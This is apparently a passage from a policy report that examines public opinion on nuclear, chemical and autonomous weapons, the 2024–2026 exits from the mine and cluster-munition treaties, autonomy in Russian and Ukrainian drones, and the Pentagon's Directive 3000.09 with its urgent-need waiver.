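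Sagan and Valentino see their results as evidence that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is shallow. Most supporters of the strikes said they wanted to save American lives or end the war quickly, and some suggested that Iranian civilians shared the blame for the war. Support for the strikes was higher among Republicans and people over 60. But when another version of the survey offered a peace that left Iran's supreme leader unpunished but without political power, about as many people chose it as the nuclear strike.

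That last result supports Carpenter and Montgomery's main objection that the original question allowed only two terrible answers. Nearly half of the people who could answer freely rejected both and wanted to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets. About 80 per cent of the whole sample knew that attacking civilians was illegal, and 45 per cent of those people chose the strike, against 72 per cent of those who got the law wrong. People who know the law may differ in other ways too, so the gap does not prove that teaching the law would change minds. The drop from 57 to 46 per cent is better evidence, because the researchers decided who read the ethics question first.

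Even on the optimistic reading, a third of respondents volunteered to kill 100,000 civilians, and almost half chose to after a reminder that it might be wrong. A government at war can also narrow the choice to two options, as the first questionnaire did. Harry Truman's defenders have described the 1945 decision in those terms. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that most Americans still support the bombings, though many wish their government had explored alternatives.

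Later studies tested which arguments change people's minds. Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* reports that support for nuclear strikes fell when respondents read realistic descriptions of burns, radiation and ruined cities. Because people in an actual crisis hear arguments from both sides, Sagan and Valentino set messages for and against nuclear use in direct competition in 2025. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counterarguments cancelled most of the messages' effects, and that legal and moral arguments lowered support much less than a warning that other states might copy the United States and use nuclear weapons against it or its allies. That warning still lowered support after people had read the replies. The same fear stood out in the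 2013 study.

Foreign public opinion may restrain governments less than they assume. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used nuclear weapons. Respondents were no less supportive when an ally or partner used them than when their own government did. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

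### Chemical weapons

Researchers have studied attitudes to gas much less. The political scientist Lauren Sukin ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judged strikes whose features varied at random, so that she could separate the effect of each feature. Expected civilian deaths mattered most to her American sample, and effectiveness mattered too, but the type of weapon still made a difference when everything else was equal. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, then conventional strikes, and they preferred cluster munitions to chemical and biological weapons.

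An aversion to one of two weapons that would kill the same number of people is some support for the idea of a taboo, because a person who cared only about results would be indifferent between them. Campaigners hope to create the same kind of aversion to autonomous weapons. But governments have had more than a century to teach the public that gas is different, while most people have never had to form an opinion about who or what selects a drone's target.

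### Autonomous weapons

Ordinary polls find clear opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed them. She varied the wording between "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons" to check whether the frightening phrase was producing the result. Ipsos surveyed people in many countries for Human Rights Watch and found about 61 per cent opposed. Campaigners cite such figures as proof that the weapons offend the public conscience, to which the Martens clause appeals.

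Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how much this opposition depends on circumstances. In his two experiments on American adults, support for developing the weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support for using them rose a good deal when they would protect American troops. In a talk reported by Colgate University's student newspaper, he said that moral qualms fade once adversaries are building and deploying the technology (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

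Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public revulsion was real, that even people who were unsure leaned towards caution, and that Horowitz's design was biased in favour of the weapons. He replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that abstract questions are also biased, since they count a pacifist who dislikes all weapons as an opponent of autonomous ones. He added that people without settled opinions give unstable answers. His approach is more useful for predicting wartime opinion, because a major war would supply the conditions he varied. Carpenter's question comes closer to what people think when no such conditions are described.

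The most detailed experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, for which Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. In the scenario, the commander of a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria must choose between two drones to strike a suspected training camp in a village. A pilot picks one drone's target, and a computer program picks the other's. The researchers varied how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

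With no information about errors, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When respondents read that the two drones were equally accurate, the odds of choosing it doubled. When they read that the piloted drone made slightly more mistakes, the odds rose another tenfold. Taken at face value, those ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to about 13 and then to about 60. A much larger advantage in accuracy added no significant further support, so a sizeable minority still did not choose the autonomous drone even when it was clearly less likely to kill civilians.

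A separate sample of 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. Much of the baseline opposition therefore seems to rest on beliefs about current technology, and better software or a persuasive ministry could change those beliefs. Some of the opposition has another source, since people who thought the two drones equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one.

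Accountability mattered less than campaigners might expect. Telling another group of respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a further sample of 1,037 people, most agreed that it would be harder to hold someone accountable for deaths caused by such a drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject it. Evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition was limited. A government that wanted to drop human approval would probably gain more public support by publishing low error rates than by promising to punish commanders.

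All these experiments used American respondents, and making terrorists the enemy may have raised approval. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann have since run a version in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* announced in February 2026. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in each country, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If these findings hold up, the American results on accuracy are not peculiar to the United States, and Chinese opinion would respond to the same arguments, though how much Chinese opinion influences Beijing is uncertain.

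### Approving a strike and breaking a promise

The drone experiments asked only about the strike, not about whether the government should break a public commitment. Rosendorf and his colleagues did not tell respondents that the United States had a directive on human judgment. Respondents might have chosen the autonomous drone and still objected to breaking a commitment, or chosen the piloted one without caring about the commitment.

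A 2007 experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz came closer to the question. Americans thought less of an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. So voters do sometimes punish inconsistency. But backing down from a threat makes a president look weak, and voters may more easily forgive one who drops a limit on weapons and can claim to be protecting soldiers. An experiment on human control would need to tell only some respondents about the promise, and vary whether the enemy had abandoned its own limits first.

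War on the Rocks reports that at least 59 per cent of respondents in Sagan and Valentino's survey said they would support a president who ordered the strike on Iran, even if they preferred another option. A leader who breaks a limit first and explains afterwards may therefore face less opposition than a poll taken beforehand would suggest.

Thinking about a war can also change what people believe the rules are. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter and Montgomery found that respondents were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they had just considered the Iran scenario than if they answered the legal question first. A real war could change beliefs about a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" even more, since the protection of civilians is a much older rule and few voters know what the phrase means.

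### From the questionnaire to the war

People who answer these surveys are at peace and risk nothing. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the usual survey scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they built their own experiment on Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real war, party leaders, generals and churches would all be telling people what to think. Carpenter and Montgomery expect this to strengthen support for limits, because someone would bring up the Geneva Conventions, but it could equally weaken it. British clergy raised the morality of area bombing in 1944, and the raids continued.

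Public support for limits must also influence the people who decide whether to use a weapon. The American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor, before voters had formed a view on it. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 article in International Organization, accepts that researchers have gathered an impressive, though contested, body of evidence on public attitudes, but argues that flaws in the theory behind this research limit what it can explain about past and future restraint. A survey can show that 56 per cent of people would accept a nuclear strike, but not whether a president would order one or whether the other 44 per cent could stop it.

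Another problem is that the commander in the Nigerian story has a piloted drone that works. In a war with heavy jamming, his only alternatives to an autonomous drone might be sending infantry or doing nothing. Horowitz's finding about protecting troops suggests that support for using the autonomous drone would then be well above 7 per cent, even if it made more mistakes than a pilot would.

### Voters, officers and experts

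Evidence on elites is thinner, and much of it comes from wargames rather than surveys. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied records of American wargames for a 2018 article and found that the officials and officers who played them were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than surveys of the public would suggest. Like survey respondents, players risk nothing, but they have to think several moves ahead against an opponent who responds. The small group of people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons therefore seems more likely than the public to hold back, largely because its members think harder about retaliation.

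The public and professional soldiers may reinforce each other's aversion to gas. The public still ranks chemical weapons among the worst, and soldiers have rarely wanted them.

Surveys of AI researchers and American local officials found signs of opposition to autonomous weapons, as Rosendorf and colleagues note. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that service members and veterans in her 2013 survey were more opposed than civilians, and that 73 per cent of those on active duty disapproved. The active-duty figure deserves little weight, because a national sample of about 1,000 adults would normally include only a handful of people on active duty. The survey is also 13 years old, and since then armies have watched drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine and a British armed forces minister has publicly argued for exceptions to human targeting.

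Neither the public nor elites seem likely to limit autonomous weapons reliably. Public opposition is widespread, but a small advantage in accuracy overturned it in one experiment, and the safety of troops did so in others. AI researchers may refuse to work on the weapons, which could delay a programme, but they would have no say over how an army used drones it already owned. Officers would, and they could keep a human decision in place for their own reasons, such as avoiding friendly fire. If officers concluded that waiting for human approval was causing deaths, the surveys give little reason to think that voters would insist on keeping it.

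## Mines, cluster munitions and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments have had to make the kind of choice that survey respondents face only hypothetically. Ukraine and five NATO members that border Russia had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The five left it because they feared a Russian attack, while Ukraine claimed to suspend it and now makes and lays mines. By contrast, neither Russia nor Ukraine had firmly promised before the war that a person would decide on each strike by weapons that can choose their own targets. The fighting can therefore show how strong the pressure against human control is, but not whether a promise would have withstood it.

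### Leaving the treaties in peacetime

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode at first can kill people later, which is the main reason a 2008 treaty bans these weapons. Lithuania joined the treaty in 2011, but its parliament voted to leave in July 2024 and the government gave notice in September. Ministers argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out an effective weapon in advance. Lithuania was the first state to leave the treaty, which Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined.

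The mine ban lost more members. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that in March 2025 ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving it, and that in April Finland's prime minister also recommended leaving. All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates they gave notice, and each exit took effect six months later.

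| State | Treaty | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of these states was at war when it left, and they had a reason not to wait, because the treaties bar members from leaving during a war. The governments also needed time to prepare, since they wanted to be able to lay mines along their borders on the first day of an invasion. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. Now Finland and Poland are preparing to bring mines back, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report. Human Rights Watch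 names Latvia and Lithuania among the states that intend to develop or acquire mines, but not Estonia.

The states that left the treaty faced few consequences. At least 22 other members expressed deep concern, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates. When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" in their final report and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Some delegations said they understood the departing states' security concerns. NATO allies had no wish to punish governments that were trying to deter Russia.

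The mine ban treaty still had 162 members in early December 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026), compared with 166 a year earlier (Landmine Monitor, 2025), before the five exits took effect and Lebanon joined. Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, and the treaty entered into force for it on 1 November (Libnanews, *Minas antipessoal*, 2026). The five exits removed only about 3 per cent of the treaty's members.

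But the treaty's losses are concentrated along Russia's border, where the rule matters most. Eight members shared a land border with Russia before the exits. Five have left, and Ukraine says it has suspended its obligations. Only Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally, remain as ordinary members. Norway's foreign minister said he regretted Finland's decision and argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines. Norway's border with Russia is short and Arctic, which makes it easier to defend without mines, so its choice is only modest evidence that a threatened state will keep a limit that makes defence harder.

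### American weapons and Ukraine's suspension

The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia used the weapon from the start of the invasion. In February 2022 the White House said Russian use of such weapons, if confirmed, might be a war crime. In July 2023 President Joe Biden approved sending American cluster shells to Ukraine. This broke no treaty, but he had to waive an American restriction on exporting cluster munitions that leave many unexploded bomblets. He called the decision very difficult and explained that Ukraine was running out of ammunition. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into Russia or cities, and to record where it used them so it could clear the ground later. Campaigners counted at least seven American transfers by October 2024.

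Mines were more awkward legally, because Ukraine had promised by treaty not to acquire them. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines as a "limited exception" to its own policy against transferring them. American officials said that Russia was now attacking with small groups of infantry on foot, and stressed that the mines need a battery to explode and become inert within weeks. The treaty still bans them. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 restrictions, which had limited American mine use to the Korean peninsula, and let regional commanders decide where to lay mines that deactivate themselves.

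At the end of June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave the mine ban treaty. Because Ukraine was at war, its exit could not take effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine therefore announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it was fighting Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that Ukraine's government argues a state fighting an international war may suspend some treaty obligations.

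The treaty contains no provision for suspension, and its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. At their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, they stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine's case is also weak under the general law of treaties. A state may suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party, but Russia never joined. A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee, and they plainly foresaw war because they included a special rule for wartime withdrawal. Ukraine's practical case is much stronger, since the treaty barred it from using anti-personnel mines against an invader that was free to use them.

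Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used newly made mines, including ones dropped by drones, according to Human Rights Watch. Some are 3D-printed, according to the AFP report. The treaty still legally binds Ukraine, but Ukraine is not keeping its promise. It had agreed to receive banned mines about eight months before it announced the suspension, so the legal argument came after the decision to set the rule aside.

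If a protocol on human control had the same withdrawal clause, an invaded state bound by it might look for a similar way out. But the mine ban was especially unsuited to reciprocity, because Russia had never accepted it and Ukraine got nothing in return for its restraint.

### Chemical agents

Russia's use of chemical agents has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both sides. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and riot-control agents such as tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. That November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that a grenade and soil samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used the grenade.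 In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russian forces were also using chloropicrin, and Ukraine attributed at least three deaths directly to chemical attacks. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks.

The agents are mostly useful because they force soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. Russia has used tear gas many times, but nobody has shown that it used nerve agents. The norm against chemical weapons has therefore weakened around tear gas, where it was always least clear, and Russia has again used chemicals against an enemy with no chemical weapons to reply with. The Chemical Weapons Convention tried to remove the ambiguity by explicitly banning tear gas in war, but the ban has not stopped Russia from using it.

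### How jamming changed the drones

Most strike drones in this war were at first flown by remote pilots. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches the picture from its camera and steers it into a target by radio. A jammer disrupts the radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. It works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot, and where hills and trees may already be blocking the signal. Pilots therefore often lost the picture in the last seconds of an attack, when they still needed it to steer.

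From 2024 Russian forces, and later Ukrainian ones, flew drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and sometimes snags or breaks. Even so, these drones are the best evidence from the war that an army can defeat jamming without taking the decision away from a human, at least over short distances.

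The other solution is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last stretch. The operator marks a target, and an onboard computer tracks it by camera and flies the drone into it, even if the link to the operator fails. According to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025 after its communications failed. One Ukrainian package guides a drone through its final 500 metres. Because a person chooses the target, the Pentagon would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous, and a rule requiring a person to select each target would allow it.

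Terminal guidance also reduces the number of drones and people needed for strikes. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that drones with terminal guidance software often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande, estimates that a strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and the commander who approves the attack. Even if the jamming stopped, an army short of soldiers would want to automate some of those jobs.

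Reliable figures do not exist, but McAuliffe judges that AI-guided drones are still a small share of the millions both sides have used. In terminal guidance, the software tracks an object that a person has picked. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a step beyond this, in which an operator guides a drone to the target area and, if contact is lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself. It may then pick the wrong one. The expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error that endangered civilians or its own side, and he expected operators to remain necessary for some time.

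### What the V2U is reported to do

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can search for and select targets with artificial intelligence. Its first known combat use was in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region. By May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who examines the wreckage. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a catapult-launched drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead and a computer that uses an Nvidia module. The drone apparently navigates by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain, so jamming satellite signals does not stop it.

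An operator could also fly the early version manually over a mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. McAuliffe writes that variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, which means nobody could have steered them after launch. That does not prove that the software chose the targets, because a cruise missile can also fly to a place a person picked beforehand without a communications link. The drone's behaviour is stronger evidence that the software chose them, but outsiders know about that behaviour mainly from Ukrainian accounts.

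In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said they detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, circled, then dived. They recognised one another, he said, by colours painted on their wings. If the account is right, the software may have failed to tell civilians from soldiers. But the Long War Journal article points out that Russia may have programmed the drones to treat civilian vehicles as targets, because soldiers on both sides drive them. A human operator under the same instructions might have attacked the same cars.

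Analysts disagree about how far this amounts to autonomy, partly because they use different tests. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) used Ukrainian technical analysis and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers to conclude that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". A few months later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U came closest. The paper uses that term for a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else itself, from its route to how it strikes. But the same paper also calls the V2U fully autonomous and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

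The statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". A V2U that follows a planned route to an area and attacks the first truck it recognises would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but fail the CSIS test. Ukrainian intelligence makes the narrower claim that the V2U searches for and selects targets autonomously, which the physical evidence supports better than any broader claim. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, so independent confirmation would help.

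The strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 raises the same difficulty. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports Ukrainian experts as saying that about six Molniya drones flew together without antennas or radio signals, and that the code in their Nvidia computers listed the kinds of object to attack. The reporters photographed computers from two other wrecked drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three people. Investigators believe that an operator sent the drones towards a place such as a petrol station and that the software then chose what to hit there, perhaps the propane tanks. McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy. If the operator meant to destroy the station, the software may only have chosen the aim point, and the Pentagon could call the drone semi-autonomous.

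Ukraine has also experimented with autonomous weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, claims that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications and let them attack whatever they found. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died (Small Wars Journal, *Line Crossed?*, 2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed, which casts doubt on whether they chose their own targets. A later case has a better source in the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that a drone which picks its own targets without a radio link had been tested in strikes on occupied Crimea but not mass-produced.

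### What Kyiv and Moscow say about the decision to strike

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it has backed UN resolutions on the human role in using force. It also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance its units openly use. An analyst interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* called keeping a person in the loop "almost an official position", but said no formal strategy or document backs it. Testing a self-targeting drone in Crimea therefore breaks no written rule of that kind.

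Ukrainian leaders have also argued for going further. In March 2026, as defence minister, Fedorov told The New York Times in *Enter the killer robots* that "only autonomous weapons" could ensure security. Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said the future of the battlefield depended on automated decision-making. He was discussing how to connect air defence, reconnaissance and other systems, so his remark does not amount to a policy of letting software choose whom to kill.

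Russia has promised less, holding that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The V2U would be compatible with that position even if everything Ukraine says about the drone is true. Bondar describes Russia's approach to regulating AI as deliberately soft, with experiments coming before legislation.

The "Army of Robots" is so far a private fundraising and recruiting effort that has not changed what the Ukrainian army allows, and headlines in September 2026 that Ukraine was launching it were misleading. Fedorov announced it in Lviv on 26 September, two months after Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, and said he was working from the private sector. *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative*, in The Indian Express, reports that he did not identify the organisation behind it. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months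 and robots to take a position without infantry within a year. *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the clip he showed was AI-generated and depicted work too complicated for Ukraine's present robots. The initiative's website calls for "full autonomy", while the narrator of its video says that people control the robots from a safe distance (NDTV, *In 'Avengers*, 2026).

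Ukraine's ground robots mainly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They completed about 112,000 such missions between January and early September 2026, most of which involved no decision to kill.

Ukrainian soldiers' distrust of the software has done more to keep people in control of attacks than any rule. The analyst interviewed by GZERO Media said every branch of the armed forces gave the same reason for keeping people in the loop, that the drones still made too many mistakes and false identifications. Some drones already had chips that could find a target and fly to it, but commanders did not let them finish the attack alone. Better software would remove that reason, and Ukraine would not have to amend any document to let drones attack on their own.

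## The Pentagon directive and its urgent-need waiver

Unlike Ukraine, the United States has a detailed written policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The policy, Directive 3000.09, includes a procedure for urgent exceptions. An American commander who wanted a drone like the one Ukraine tested in Crimea would need one senior official in Washington to request an exception and another to grant it.

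### Which weapons need senior review

In 2023, the US Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The new version requires senior review of every autonomous weapon unless it is exempt. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

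At the first stage, the officials review the weapon's design and the plans for testing it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions. At the second stage, they must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental while troops fight with it.

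Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
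- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

None of these exemptions lets a weapon choose people to kill. Mines, which also attack without an operator's decision, fall outside the directive altogether.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets if they lost communications, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version omits that rule. The omission has a limited effect, because a drone built to find its own target after losing its link has an autonomous mode and therefore still needs senior review.

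An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those approved. A war could change all five within months. The directive does not define "substantially", and Human Rights Watch wants more clarity about who decides when a weapon needs review.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. In January 2023 an official would not tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since. But according to Lawfare, some of the department's leaders had seen the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, so it may have discouraged some proposals before they reached the reviewers.

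### What the waiver removes and what it leaves

The directive covers the waiver in one sentence. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, to waive the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, the Deputy Secretary may waive one or both stages of the review. The 2012 wording was stricter in two ways.

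| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The three reviewing officials, apparently together | Any one of four officials |
| Who grants it | The Deputy Secretary | The Deputy Secretary |
| Legal review | The waiver cannot remove it | The waiver sentence does not mention it, but a separate paragraph requires it |
| Time limit | None stated | None stated |

The waiver suspends only the paragraph that requires the approvals and the section that explains how officials give them. Under the rest of the directive, the armed services must still design weapons that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, test them rigorously, have lawyers review them and train their operators. Commanders must still follow the law of war.

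In the senior review, three officials from outside the service that wants the weapon check that the service has met its duties under the directive. Under a waiver, those duties remain, but the service largely judges its own compliance. A service short of weapons in a war is unlikely to judge itself as strictly as outsiders would.

The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, does not define urgency, and does not require written reasons or a review of the weapon once the emergency has passed. The Deputy Secretary could write such conditions into a particular waiver. Without them, a weapon that entered service in the first week of a war could stay in service after the war ended.

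### A request in the first week of a war

Suppose enemy jamming has grounded a commander's piloted drones. He asks for drones that can, without human supervision, search a strip of enemy-held forest and attack any soldiers they find.

His staff might first try to exempt the drones by describing them as semi-autonomous, on the grounds that he has selected a "specific target group", the enemy company in the forest. That argument is weak if the drones would attack soldiers from any unit they met, because their target would then be a general class. The drones are therefore autonomous, and they fail the other exemptions because they are lethal, unsupervised and aimed at people.

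If senior Pentagon officials had approved these drones before the war for attacking soldiers in similar terrain, the commander would need neither a new review nor a waiver. If they had approved them only for attacking armoured vehicles, the change of target would require a new review. Decisions that officials made quietly in peacetime could therefore matter more than the waiver.

If no approval covers the drones, the commander cannot use them on his own authority, because the directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons outside the exemptions without specific approval. He reports his need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Vice Chairman then asks the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, which the Deputy Secretary can grant. The directive sets no minimum time for these steps, so they could all happen in a day.

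The service that owns the drones must still test them and have its lawyers review them. The lawyers should ask whether the software can recognise a civilian or a wounded or surrendering soldier, since the law of war protects all of them. That might delay the drones more than the waiver request did. But the directive sets no minimum length for testing, and a service under pressure could decide that a few days of trials were rigorous enough.

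The requirement for human judgment would probably not stop the drones either. The commander chose the forest, the hour and the number of drones, and the Pentagon could argue that those choices met the requirement for an appropriate level of human judgment. When the department reissued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied public opinion on autonomous weapons, ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

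With a waiver, the commander could have his drones within days or weeks without anyone breaking the directive, but only if the drones and their software already existed.

### Who can rewrite the directive

The Deputy Secretary of Defense both grants the waivers and signs the directive. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version and Kathleen Hicks the 2023 one. A Deputy Secretary who was granting waivers repeatedly could therefore sign a new version with a wider exemption that made the waivers unnecessary.

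The 2023 revision shows how the department can change a commitment in small steps during peacetime. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch broadly agrees. Some changes made the directive stricter. For example, a weapon must now keep to an intended area as well as an intended time, and the text specifies which modifications need a new review. Other changes loosened it. The 2012 version said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one says it will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The department also deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats had objected to in the treaty talks. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, thought the revision seemed intended to make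 it easier for autonomous weapons to pass review.

Two statutes require the Pentagon to inform Congress, though the directive itself does not. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports to the committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both duties apply after the fact, and neither lets the committees block a decision. In the case of the forest, members of Congress might not learn about the drones until the next annual report.

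The Department of Homeland Security recently went further than the Pentagon on waivers. It quietly revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, which the Pentagon's waiver sentence does not require.

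### The order to update it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and penalises suppliers that repeatedly limit how the government uses their systems.

The Pentagon had published no new directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The update may be late, or officials may have finished it and withheld it. The latter is realistic because the department had already adopted other important guidance that year without publishing it.

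In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in a June article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The chapter also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018.

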